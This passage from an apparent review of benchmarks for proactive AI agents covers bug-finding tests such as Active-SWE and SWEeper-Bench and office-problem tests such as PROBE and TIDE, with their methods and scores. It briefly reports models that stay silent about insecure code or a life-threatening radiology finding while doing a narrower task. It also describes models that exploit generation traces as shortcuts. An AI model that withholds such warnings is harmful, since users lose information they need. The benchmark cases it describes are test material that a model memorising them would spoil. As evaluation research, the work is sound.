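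Tang and colleagues would not count choices about how to carry out a request as proactive. They do count a search for information if the task does not entail it, so their boundary is not perfectly sharp. Reproducing a reported bug seems to be reactive, since a careful repair usually requires it.

*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) takes a more generous view and treats the choice of what information to pursue as a form of proactivity. In its example, a customer wants to change the boots in a pending order to size 8 and gives only a name and ZIP code. One agent asks sixteen times for an email address and order number that the customer can't supply. A better agent looks up the account, finds the order there and finds the boots in the right size.

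Levy and colleagues score this with a "need graph", which lists the evidence a task requires and shows which pieces the agent can identify only after finding others. They built the graphs from existing question-answering benchmarks. On one of these benchmarks, a small model trained to ask better questions found 89.5% of the required evidence, while the same model without that training found 78.3% with the same number of questions. In a simulated shop, the training more than doubled the share of customer-service tasks that the agent completed.

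So initiative within a task is measurable and useful. A good GAIA score is probably some evidence of it, because many GAIA questions also require the agent to find one fact before it can look for the next, although the question often spells out the steps. But all the evidence in a need graph helps with a request that somebody has already made. An agent that finds the boots without help might still fail to mention that a second order is going to the customer's old address.

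### Whether ordinary scores predict noticing

Noticing unstated needs may be part of being capable, in which case a high SWE-bench score would predict it even though SWE-bench doesn't measure it. Harfi and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They scored 16 models on 198 scripted conversations, at 624 turns where the user had implied a need without stating it, and compared the results with the models' scores on six standard benchmarks.

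One test of initiative used three kinds of case. In "emergent" cases, the model had to infer a need from a single detail, and in "critical" cases it had to combine several details. In "recovery" cases, the user had signalled that the task was finished, and the model had to offer something useful based on an earlier detail. For instance, a user who has finished preparing an event installation says she will load her hatchback the next day. A good reply would be to suggest packing in reverse order, so that the things she needs first come out first.

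The average correlation with the standard benchmarks was 0.80 for emergent cases and 0.86 for critical ones. These are about as high as the standard benchmarks' correlations with one another, so the objection is largely right for these cases. For recovery cases, the average correlation was only 0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.71. Kimi-K2.6 performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, but it passed 7.4% of the recovery cases, while GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%.

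One plausible explanation is that ordinary scores predict whether a model will notice an unstated need fairly well when the need is attached to a request still in progress, and less well once the request is finished. The evidence for this is limited. Fourteen of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the recovery cases, and scores bunched near the bottom tend to weaken a correlation. The models also ranged from very small to among the strongest then available, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. Users choosing between the best agents face a much narrower range. On SWE-bench Verified, the leaders are now within a point of one another, so their ranking there can predict very little.

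Li and colleagues' results on code support the same conclusion. Three models that resolved 57% to 59% of a set of bugs when given bug reports resolved 17% to 26% without them, so the spread between the models grew from about two points to nine. The study covered only three models, and all of them were still told to look for bugs. Harfi and colleagues scored only turns where there was something worth adding. Neither study can show whether ordinary scores predict the ability to stay silent.

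### When the request is to be proactive

An agent told to look for problems is still responding to a request. The Active-SWE prompt gives the agent the role of a senior engineer doing "proactive bug fixing", lists the kinds of fault to look for and warns it not to stop after the first. PROBE also instructs its agents to find a problem and choose a response from a list of actions. Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that deciding when to act remains unsolved.

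Both benchmarks are partly reactive by the standard applied to SWE-bench above. They are still an advance because the agent has to find the problem, but the task setup already fixes when the agent acts and whether it has permission. Stating which decisions a benchmark leaves to the agent is more informative than labelling it reactive or proactive.

A good test can still include an instruction, since something has to start the agent, and a deployed agent will usually have a general one such as "keep the shop running". Tang and colleagues' definition allows a task specification to state only a broad objective like this. The agent can still show initiative, because it isn't told that refunds are wrong or that today is the day to mention it.

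### The case for fixed tasks

The creators of the three benchmarks never claimed to test initiative. The criticism applies to readers who treat the scores as a measure of it. *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, for example, lists GAIA as a test of proactivity.

A low score is also more informative about initiative than a high one. An agent that cannot repair the refund function when given a full report is unlikely to repair it without one, although it might still notice the error and tell somebody. A high score shows that an agent can make repairs when asked, but not whether it would notice a problem on its own, choose the right time to act, or recognise when it needs permission.

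The strongest argument for fixed tasks is that they make results comparable, but they don't guarantee it. ToolBench's requests were fixed, yet when Guo and colleagues repeated part of the original evaluation, ToolLLaMA's pass rate with the search method was 34%, against a reported 57%. SWE-bench and GAIA owe much of their reliability to their answer keys, which work even if the agent never sees a request. For example, the test for the refund fault runs the same way whether or not the agent has read the report.

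An answer key for whether an interruption was worthwhile is harder to write, because people disagree about it. In Levy and colleagues' study, two raters agreed 88% of the time on whether a question reached a need that the request never stated, but only 68% of the time on which of two questions was better to ask. Grading whether an agent found a hidden problem may therefore be nearly as reliable as grading a SWE-bench patch, but grading whether it should have spoken up probably won't be.

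## Turning a bug-fixing benchmark into a bug-finding one

A builder can turn a bug-fixing benchmark into a bug-finding one by keeping the tests and withholding the bug report. Li and colleagues did this for Active-SWE, published in August 2026.

### How Li and colleagues built the tasks

Like SWE-bench, Active-SWE starts from pull requests on GitHub. The procedure has five steps:

1. Li and colleagues collected merged pull requests from 87 popular projects in eight programming languages. They kept those that came with an issue report, a fix and tests.
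2. Three language models read each pull request and voted on what kind of bug it fixed. There were six kinds, such as faulty logic and missing error handling. A seventh label covered new features, tidying and other changes that fix no bug, and Li and colleagues discarded everything that received it.
3. An agent set up a working copy of each project from before the fix and ran the tests, which sorted them into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass groups.
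4. Li and colleagues threw away the issue report. Every task instead has the same general instruction, to find and fix high-impact bugs, and a list of the files that the developers' fix changed.
5. For harder tasks, they sorted each project's pull requests by date and merged neighbouring pairs. The agent receives the project as it stood before the earlier fix. They kept a merged task only if its fail-to-pass tests were exactly those of the two pull requests combined, which confirms that both bugs were already there.

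This produced 1,411 tasks from single pull requests and 252 merged tasks. The main experiments used 400 of these, including 100 merged tasks.

The voting was meant to leave only bugs that an agent could discover, but the voting models were given the issue report and the fix. Their votes therefore show that a bug is real, but not that a careful reader could find it from the code alone. For example, someone who doesn't know the online shop's refund policy might reasonably think that refunding the full list price was deliberate. If Active-SWE contains many bugs like that, no agent could honestly score close to 100%.

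### Scoring the search and the repair

Two of the scores measure whether the agent looked in the right place. A *hunk* is a block of neighbouring lines that a patch changes. *Localisation recall* is the share of the developers' hunks that the agent's patch matches, and *localisation precision* is the share of the agent's hunks that match one of the developers'. If the developers fixed the refund fault by changing two hunks, and an agent changed five, one of which matches, the agent's recall is 50% and its precision is 20%.

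The *resolved rate* works as it does in SWE-bench, so an agent must fix both bugs to resolve a merged task.

Li and colleagues added another check because an agent may fix real bugs that nobody had recorded. After finishing its patch, the agent writes one test for each bug it identifies as fixed. Each test must fail on the old code and pass on the patched code. A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, then decides which fixes address real bugs and which test reproduces which bug. The agent gets credit for the task only if all its tests behave as required and every bug fixed by its patch has a test.

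This check is weaker than the resolved rate. A test that fails before a patch and passes after it shows only that the patch changed the program's behaviour. An agent that wrongly decided that refunds should exclude delivery charges could write such a test for its own mistake, so the result depends on the judge. Human experts gave credit for 68% of a sample and the judge for 69%, which is reassuring, although similar totals don't prove that they agreed case by case. The all-or-nothing rule may also favour agents that attempt little. Claude Opus 4.8 earned credit on 75.0% of tasks with an average of 1.2 tests, while GPT-5.5 earned it on 65.5% with an average of 3.0.

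### What the agents lost without the report

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 17 models, resolved 20.0% of the 400 tasks. The weakest, a small Qwen model, resolved 5.0%. On the subset of tasks that Li and colleagues ran both with and without issue reports, Claude Opus 4.8's resolution rate fell from 59% with the reports to 26% without them, and GLM-5.2's fell from 58% to 17%.

Comparing results with and without bug reports separates finding bugs from fixing them. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 41% of the subset even when a report described the bug, so those failures don't measure its ability to notice bugs. Without reports, it resolved a little under half as many tasks as it did with them, and GLM-5.2 resolved a little under a third as many.

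In the full collection, Kimi-K2.6 resolved 13.8% of the single tasks and 1.2% of the merged ones. Much of that drop is to be expected, because an agent with a 13.8% chance of fixing each of two unrelated bugs would fix both only 1.9% of the time.

Li and colleagues then took away the file list. They gave GLM-5.2 all of pflag and Click, two libraries for building command-line programs, each with ten recorded bugs. When the agent had to review a whole project in one run, it fixed none of the bugs. When it reviewed two files at a time until it had covered everything, it fixed two in pflag and one in Click.

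Twenty bugs are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a larger experiment found the same pattern. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026; not the PROBE of Pasternak and colleagues) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. When GPT-5.6 Luna audited each project in a single session, it reported only 65 bugs in total and found 0.9% of the recorded ones. It found 7.6% when it worked over 740 sessions, each given a small group of files and background on the project.

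Agents seem to stop looking far too early. The 65 reports come to about three per project, and the average project had 57,000 lines of code. Splitting up the work helps, but it means the tester decides how thoroughly to search. That decision is part of taking initiative, so a proactive agent would have to make it for itself.

### Giving the agent fewer hints

An Active-SWE agent is told to look for bugs and given a list of files that contain them. The typical single task comes from a project of about 900 files, and the developers' fix changed just one of them, so the list often names only one file. An agent that has learned that the listed files always contain a bug also has a strong reason to keep editing, whereas an agent reviewing ordinary code should sometimes conclude that nothing is wrong. When five bug-free files were added to the list, GLM-5.2 still resolved 15% of tasks, but with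 20 added it resolved 10%.

Other benchmarks give different hints. *TestExplora* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) uses documentation as the only clue to what the code should do. The agent receives a description of certain functions and must write tests that expose a bug in them. It sees the functions' code in the *white-box* setting but not in the *black-box* setting. It succeeds if at least one of its tests fails on the old code and passes on the developers' repaired version. The benchmark has 2,389 tasks from 482 projects.

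The best model succeeded 16.06% of the time. GPT-5-mini using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model explore the project, reached 17.27%, or 29.7% with five attempts. The failures usually came from tests that were correct but missed the bug. In one white-box comparison, 85% of GPT-5-mini's tests passed on the repaired code, but it exposed the bug in only 7.5% of the pull requests.

TestExplora solves part of the refund problem, because the agent can learn from the documentation that refunds should match the price paid. But Liu and colleagues found that real projects rarely document their functions well enough, so they had another agent write the descriptions. This is risky because a description based on the faulty code may present the fault as intended, and one based on the repaired code may reveal the answer. The agent also still knows which functions to test.

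*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the vaguest hints. It tests them on 200 web applications with one recorded bug each. The agent gets the code, a running copy of the application and a one-sentence request that names a product area, such as board sharing in the project-planning tool Focalboard. The best of 15 agents fixed the recorded bug in 59.0% of the applications. Five agents that had scored between 35% and 51.5% all reached about 96% when given a description of the bug.

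Yao and colleagues also found that agents located the faulty feature in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. In Focalboard, for example, a board that one user shares with another never appears in the second user's sidebar. Yao and colleagues closely examined four agents' runs. All four agents reached the empty sidebar, but only two fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5 decided that the behaviour was intended because the project's existing tests expected it. A final score doesn't show whether an agent failed because it never reached the faulty behaviour or because it saw the behaviour and didn't recognise it as a problem.

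### Real bugs that the answer key lacks

A patch that doesn't match the developers' fix can still be correct if the agent repaired the recorded bug somewhere else. For example, the agent could correct the refund in the function that calls the faulty one. The patch would still pass the tests, even though its localisation recall might be zero. Li and colleagues saw some successful repairs of this kind.

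The agent may also have fixed a different bug from the recorded one. This is harder to handle because the patch then fails the recorded tests and looks like a miss. This happens often. When human experts compared the bugs that had passed Li and colleagues' test-based check with the recorded ones, only 48.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 9.6% of GPT-5.5's matched.

Paina and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale. None of their ten models found more than 20.8% of the recorded bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched one. Most of the unmatched reports still appear to be correct. When a panel of language models tried to demonstrate a sample of these bugs with working examples, it confirmed 84% of them. A person who graded 180 of the sampled reports, without knowing the panel's verdicts, agreed with it on 93% of those that both could decide.

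The answer key is incomplete partly because maintainers haven't finished fixing the bugs. From the pace of repairs, Paina and colleagues estimated that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the bugs present at the start of 2025 within five to ten years. If an agent reported exactly those bugs, only 26% to 47% of its reports would match the 2,457 bugs recorded in the key. The key also contains errors. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of its entries by hand and rejected 12.

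Not every valid report is worth making. Agents tended to find local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic, which made up 18.5% of their reports but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a type of input it was supposed to support. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs agents reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. Some of those may be serious bugs nobody has noticed, but many are probably too minor to bother with.

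The number of reports matters too. At its medium setting, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 6,675 across the 20 projects, or about 334 per project. A developer who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 55 hours per project. An agent that sent the developer all of them would be a poor proactive assistant even if every report were true.

One way around an incomplete answer key is to give credit for anything that demonstrably breaks. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) scores a model on how many distinct ways it can crash a program, up to a limit. This method would miss the bug in the refund function, which pays out too much money without crashing.

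For faults like that, a builder should probably use the recorded bugs only to measure how many known problems an agent finds, and have people or a tested panel of models check a sample of its other reports. The benchmark also needs a separate score for whether those reports were worth the developer's time, because neither the tests nor the panel can measure that.

### Working out what the team cares about

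A team's past bug fixes are some evidence of its priorities, and Google Labs has used such fixes to build a preliminary benchmark. Bui and Evangelopoulos had proposed measures for proactive coding agents but reported no results, and this benchmark is a first attempt to provide some.

The builders took 705 bugs from Google's internal code and the 1,178 code changes associated with them, and grouped those close in time and similar in meaning. They assume such a group usually reflects one larger goal. For example, a run of sandbox timeouts, configuration failures and unreliable network tests suggests the team wants to make its sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) more dependable. The agent explores the code and suggests what needs attention, and the builders check whether its suggestions fit the goal.

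After one round of exploration, the agent's suggestions scored an average of 4.5 out of 5 for relevance, and it did well on straightforward problems but less well on complex ones. A correct suggestion appeared among its top five 33% of the time after two rounds and 57% of the time after three.

This is closer to initiative than finding one faulty line, since the agent has to decide what matters. But the goals are guesses, because engineers may fix similar bugs in the same week due to a shared goal, or because one of them was on call or a customer complained. Asking the engineers to check a sample of the inferred goals would show how often the guesses are right. A top-five score is also generous for an agent meant to interrupt people, since four of the five suggestions can be useless.

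### Meeting a fault during other work

All of these benchmarks tell the agent to look for something. The Polish translation task, where the agent comes across the faulty refund function during other work, would reveal more about proactive behaviour. No published experiment appears to have done this with a coding agent and a recorded bug. In November 2026, Patel, Liao and colleagues reviewed earlier work on bug-finding agents in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* and concluded that the agent always knew it was looking for bugs.

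Patel and colleagues' own benchmark, Foresight-SWE, comes close. It has 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second fixed a defect the first had introduced. The agent receives an ordinary description of the first change and no instruction to look for problems. Patel and colleagues then run the tests from both pull requests. Across 11 models, agents completed the stated task 60.7% of the time on average, but completed it without introducing the defect only 14.8% of the time.

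One task was to change the order of two operations in a Python library. Users often supplied a generator, a source of values that a program can read only once, and the new order made the library read it twice. All 11 models missed the problem, which the developers later repaired with a one-line change.

Five of the models also attempted the later repairs with a description of the defect and succeeded 91.2% of the time. The same five had completed the original task and avoided the defect in only 19.9% of cases. The comparison is slightly unfair, because an agent that foresaw the defect but failed the original task got no credit. Without that condition, the five models still passed only 27.6% of the tests for the later defects on average. Asking agents to consider unstated edge cases raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 18.4% to 31.6%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 17.0% to 13.7%.

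Foresight-SWE tests whether agents anticipate the consequences of their own changes, not whether they mention a fault that was already there. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) did test agents on code with existing faults. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, agents had to fill in a missing piece of code. In each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version.

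Ignorance doesn't fully explain this. When asked to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. They seem to have used the existing insecure code as a model without judging it. But Sun and colleagues scored only the new code, so their results don't show whether any agent warned the user about the old flaw.

An older study of chatbots, *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025), did measure such warnings. It tested Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on two sets of programming questions from the website Stack Overflow, 300 in total, that contained insecure code. One user asked why stray characters appeared at the end of some web addresses. The user's code also switched off the check that a website is genuine, which would let an attacker intercept the traffic. All three models explained the stray characters, but none mentioned the security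 risk. Across both sets, the models warned about the insecure code only 12.6% to 40% of the time.

This has the right structure, because the user asks about one thing and the code contains another problem. But these models are several generations old, and the question included the faulty code. An agent in a large project reads far more text, most of it irrelevant, and may never open the faulty file.

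Silence can also mean that the model couldn't recognise the problem. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, controlled for this by giving models the same medical case under different instructions. Each of 64 written radiology cases described a lung nodule and an unrelated, life-threatening finding. When asked to report everything significant, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in almost every case. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, it mentioned that finding in only 8%. Shin counts an omission only if the same model reported the finding under the open instruction, so the result can't be due to a lack of medical knowledge. The cases were artificial and the models old, but the method would transfer well to code.

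A planted fault is better evidence of proactive behaviour than a planted solution. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes an experiment that put complete solutions in the agents' surroundings. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a test that uses simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. They may have lacked curiosity, or they may have thought that using a leaked answer would be cheating.

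The data for the missing experiment already exist. Paina and colleagues' collection records where each bug was in the code at the start of 2025. A benchmark builder could search the following months for an ordinary pull request that changed the same file without fixing the bug, and use its description as the task. The same agent would do this task and, separately, review the file under an open instruction, as in Shin's design. Suppose it reports the bug in the review but not during the task, and the log shows that it opened the faulty lines both times. Then it probably either didn't notice the bug while doing other work or chose not to mention it.

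In the twin task, where the bug has been repaired, a warning isn't necessarily a false alarm, because the file may well contain other real bugs. Someone would have to check each warning before counting it against the agent.

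## Hiding problems in a workplace record

A recorded bug comes with tests that show whether an agent has repaired it, but office work rarely comes with a recorded answer to check against. If a contract stalls because two colleagues each think the other is handling it, no test fails, and the company may never write down what went wrong. Real mailboxes are also private and slow to label by hand. For PROBE (Proactive Resolution of Bottlenecks), Pasternak and colleagues therefore invented both the problem and the office around it, so they know the answer to each case.

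### Building a case

PROBE has 1,000 cases based on 235 people. Language models, chiefly GPT-4.1, write almost everything in a case:

1. Starting from a LinkedIn profile, they invent a workplace, including the person's colleagues, clients, working habits, priorities and recurring difficulties.
2. They write one *bottleneck*, PROBE's term for a hidden problem. It has to matter to this person, be something the person can act on, and be discoverable from a limited set of documents.
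3. They write a list of possible actions, exactly one of which resolves the bottleneck. The descriptions may not name the people or events involved.
4. They plan how to spread the evidence over several emails, calendar entries and documents, each covering a different aspect, and then write them.
5. They add about 75 distractors, which are documents of similar length that fit the person's job but have no bearing on the bottleneck. One prompt asks for extra detail and signs of urgency, to make distractors harder to tell from evidence.

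The average case has 79 documents and about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), roughly the length of a novel. The agent also receives the person's profile and a list of 24 to 27 actions.

### One case from search to resolution

In Pasternak and colleagues' published example, the user is Connor Smith, a manager at PwC UK who advises on mergers and acquisitions in financial services. An outside data firm has sent him an extract he needs for a valuation report due for review on Monday. The file is in the format of SAS, a statistics program, instead of Excel. Connor's ticket asking IT to convert it has been open for three days without a response.

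Connor opened the ticket, so he already knows about the file. He may not have noticed that nobody has answered and that Monday is close.

The first score is for *search*, in which the agent lists the documents that reveal the problem. Precision (P) is the share of the listed documents that are real evidence, and recall (R) is the share of the evidence documents that the agent lists. PROBE combines the two into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R). If four documents contain the evidence and the agent lists three, two of them correct, its precision is 67%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 57%.

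For *identification*, the agent describes the problem and an LLM judge checks four essential details: who is blocked, who is blocking them, which piece of work is affected, and the root cause. The score is 0 if any of these is wrong, missing or vague, 0.5 if all four are right, and 1 if the remaining details, such as the deadline and the systems involved, are also right. An agent that reported that Connor was still waiting for the data would score 0, because the data has arrived, but in the wrong format. An agent that left out only Monday's deadline would score 0.5.

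*Resolution*, which PROBE calls task execution, requires the agent to choose an action and fill in its parameters. Connor has 26 possible actions, such as compiling a weekly market summary or cancelling a redundant meeting. The published example doesn't mark the right one, but "escalate an unresolved technical support ticket" clearly fits. That action requires the ticket number, a reason and the desired timeframe. A wrong action scores 0. The right action scores 1 with all the critical parameters, 0.5 with most of them, and 0 if the judge finds the parameters inadequate. The agent never carries out the action. In a comparison of benchmarks, *HALO* (2026) notes that PROBE's action score covers only the selection and its parameters.

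Having a single right action is somewhat artificial. Connor could also ask the data firm to resend the extract in Excel, which might be quicker, but his list doesn't include this action, even though his profile mentions that he raises data-quality problems with the firm. A fixed list makes grading much easier, but it prevents PROBE from rewarding a better solution than the one its builders planned.

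### What the models scored in 2025

| System | Search F1 | Identification | Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| ReWOO with GPT-5-mini | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
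| ReACT with GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Reflexion with GPT-5-mini | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Pasternak and colleagues describe the best resolution score as 40% end-to-end success, which is a little misleading. The score is an average of zeros, halves and ones, so an agent could reach 0.40 by resolving 40% of the cases fully or 80% of them partly. It also doesn't depend on the two earlier scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.19 on resolution but only 0.04 on identification, because it described problems in general terms and the judge requires specifics.

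GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, identified problems about as well as GPT-5 but did very badly at listing the documents that revealed them. Pasternak and colleagues suspect that some models take shortcuts and reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. But the models received all the documents in one prompt, so GPT-4.1-mini may instead have read the right emails and failed to cite them properly.

The last three rows show agent frameworks, programs that let a model work in repeated steps. ReACT alternates between reasoning and looking things up, Reflexion retries after criticising its own attempts, and ReWOO plans its searches in advance. All three used GPT-5-mini, which scored close to GPT-5 when it had every document in its prompt. Inside the frameworks, it had to find the documents through semantic search and database queries, and its resolution score fell to 0.11 or less.

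This is probably the most important result for anyone building a proactive agent. A real employee's records don't fit in one prompt, so a deployed agent has to search them. It is hard to search for a problem without knowing what it is. The frameworks may also have been a poor fit, since Pasternak and colleagues adapted them from other kinds of task with only minor changes. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

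When models misidentified the problem, the most common error was a wrong root cause, which appeared in 73.8% of identification failures on average, from 64.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 84.8% for Kimi K2. This category includes cases where the model never found the cause, so some of these errors are search failures. Models also confused the people involved in 47% to 78% of these identification failures.

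Choosing an action was easier. Only about 10% of the action errors made after a correct identification came from picking the wrong action. Most of the others involved parameters, usually a missing critical one. In Connor's case, that would mean escalating the ticket without giving its number.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published PROBE scores for the leading models of 2026, so 0.40 may not be the current limit.

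### What people scored

Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science each tried 25 shortened cases. The full cases were too long for them, so Pasternak and colleagues cut each one to about 1,000 tokens by removing the distractors and summarising the evidence. The three averaged 0.71 on identification and 0.67 on resolution. Their agreement was 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

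Pasternak and colleagues take this as evidence that the length of the record is the main difficulty. That may well be true, but there are no human scores on the full cases. Removing the distractors also removes the need to notice anything. The human scores therefore show that most of the problems make sense once somebody has collected the evidence, but they aren't a human baseline for the models' 0.40.

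The human scores suggest that a perfect score may be impossible. Two of the three people scored only 0.56 on resolution, even though they had all the relevant evidence on a page or two. They had a time limit and didn't do these jobs for a living, but they probably also lost some points because the rubrics were strict or because the right actions were less obvious than the benchmark's builders thought.

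The LLM judge adds some noise. Two people graded 100 of GPT-4.1's outputs and agreed with each other 85% of the time, while the judge agreed with people 81% of the time. Like ToolBench's judge, it is too imprecise to separate close scores, such as GPT-5's 0.42 and Claude Opus 4.1's 0.43 on identification.

### Traces that give the answer away

When a language model writes the documents for a fictional office, it may leave clues that reveal the planted problem. For example, if the evidence documents all mention the same ticket number and the distractors have no links to other documents, an agent could find the evidence by looking for repeated numbers, without understanding what had gone wrong.

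To look for such traces, Pasternak and colleagues asked GPT-5 after each round of generation to find patterns in sample cases and to favour those patterns over independent reasoning. They generated the final benchmark only once GPT-5 could no longer solve any of the samples from patterns alone.

The procedure is sensible, but they used only five cases. If a shortcut worked in 20% of all cases, a random sample of five would include none of those cases about a third of the time. With 95% confidence, five clean cases rule out only shortcuts that work in more than about 45% of cases. Sixty clean cases would lower that figure to about 5%.

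Connor's case contains at least two hints of this kind. His profile lists getting timely input from other teams as a recurring difficulty, which nearly describes his problem. Also, most of his 26 actions are routine, and only about four sound like responses to something that has stalled: escalating the support ticket, sending a reminder about time records, following up with the central finance team, and chasing a client's information. An agent could narrow the list to these four without opening an email, but it would still need the ticket number to score well, which makes guessing much less rewarding. A builder could measure how much guessing helps by giving models the profile and the actions but no documents, and publishing those scores next to the ordinary ones.

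Pasternak and colleagues did run a larger test of another risk, that a model finds problems more easily when a related model wrote the case. They had three models each generate 53 cases and then tested GPT-5 on all of them:

| Model that wrote the cases | GPT-5's search F1 | GPT-5's end-to-end success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.951 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.882 | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.564 | 26.4% |

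GPT-5 was far better at finding evidence written by its own model family. Pasternak and colleagues conclude that each family leaves traces in what it writes, so they used several generators for the full benchmark. But Claude Sonnet 4 may also write harder cases. Telling these explanations apart would require testing a Claude model on the same three sets. If it did best on the cases written by Claude, family traces would be the likely cause. If it also struggled with them, those cases would probably be harder. The end-to-end results are less clear, since GPT-5 did only slightly better on GPT-5-mini's cases than on Claude's.

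GPT-4.1 was the primary generator, so GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 on search in the main results might partly reflect familiarity with GPT-4.1's writing. The two models tied on resolution, which gives no sign of a similar advantage there.

The number of distractors also affects the scores. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 searched about equally well with 50 distractors, but with 100 their F1 scores fell to 0.377, 0.293 and 0.256 respectively. Pasternak and colleagues chose 75 because that was the most their computing budget allowed, so a PROBE score describes performance on a record of one size, which is many times smaller than a manager's real mailbox.

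Synthetic distractors can also have the opposite fault of containing a problem that nobody intended. The prompts ask for distractors that seem urgent and important but have no connection with the bottleneck. If a distractor mentions a safety training course that Connor's team has missed, he would probably want to know, yet an agent that reported it would score 0. Answer keys for real software have the same weakness, as Paina and colleagues' valid but unmatched bug reports showed. Unintended problems are less likely in an invented office, because the builder controls every document, but somebody still has to check the distractors for them.

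### A problem in every case

Every PROBE case contains exactly one problem and one correct action, so silence is never the right answer. Tang and colleagues make the same point in their survey, which lists PROBE as testing assistance only.

Bui and Evangelopoulos say PROBE scores false interruptions and missed opportunities, but its published metrics don't support this. A false interruption can occur only when no interruption is needed, and PROBE has no such cases. An agent that misses the problem scores 0 for identification, but so does one that finds it and names the wrong colleague. An unsure agent should always guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank one. Only search precision discourages overreaching, and it applies to the documents an agent cites, not to whether the agent should have spoken.

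There is always exactly one problem, so the agent also never has to rank several or decide when to stop looking. Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge two further simplifications: the user's situation never changes, and one action always resolves the problem. In a real workplace, IT might convert the file before the agent acts, or Connor's ticket might need a second escalation.

### Several problems in one workspace

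*TIDE* (2026), published in June by a team at KAIST in South Korea, removes one of these simplifications. The team extended PROBE's generation process to create 30 workspaces, each with four to six problems hidden among 88 to 113 documents, for a total of 150 problems. The agent isn't told how many problems there are.

The team's proposed method makes the model search for problems in rounds. In each round, the model rereads the whole workspace and a list of the problems it has already reported, then proposes a few new ones, citing evidence and suggesting an action for each. It stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round turns up no new problems. The model also receives 20 templates based on solved cases. One template describes a report whose source exists in conflicting versions as a deadline approaches, and lists what to look for: the report and its source, the conflicting copies, and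 the person who can settle which is right.

The main measure is *coverage*. To calculate it, the evaluation pairs each planted problem with the proposal that best cites its evidence, grades that proposal, and averages the grades over all the planted problems. Two of the four models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Flash, came out in 2026. Their scores are the closest available figures to PROBE scores for newer models, although the cases and the grading differ too much for a direct comparison.

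| Model | Identification, one pass | Identification, in rounds | Resolution, one pass | Resolution, in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.9% | 67.6% | 49.7% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43.0% | 70.1% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 32.4% | 50.5% | 27.1% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.5% | 35.8% | 11.8% | 31.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's low scores may have a technical cause, because a model was scored as making no proposals when a workspace was too long for it to read.

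More computing alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the team ran ten copies of GPT-5 mini independently and merged their proposals, identification coverage was 27.2%, well below that of a single pass, because the copies kept finding the same one or two obvious problems. Telling them to look for less obvious ones raised coverage only to 33.6%. Showing the model its earlier findings worked much better and cost about the same as the ten copies, roughly 44 cents per workspace.

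In one workspace, a manager's volunteer-tracking platform counts some check-ins twice, so the reported hours are too high. The supplier has a correction ready but can't install it until IT security approves access, and the manager is due to present the figures to senior leaders on March 20. A single pass reported only an unrelated stalled purchasing request. The multi-round method found the platform error in its third round, cited all five relevant documents, and proposed escalating it to the right person.

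The templates contributed less than the rounds. With GPT-5 mini, coverage of the evidence was 47.6% in one pass, 62.5% in rounds without templates and 69.1% in rounds with them. The 20 solved cases involved different people from the test cases, but the same process generated both. Part of the gain from templates may therefore come from teaching the model how that process creates problems, rather than how problems arise in offices.

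The team also tested the method on 146 real bugs from 11 Python projects. They grouped the bugs so that several were present in the same version of a project, then asked the models to find them. Gemini 3.5 Flash's identification coverage was 21.9%, compared with 70.1% in the invented workspaces. The gap is consistent with invented problems being easier to find than real ones, although code also differs from email in many ways.

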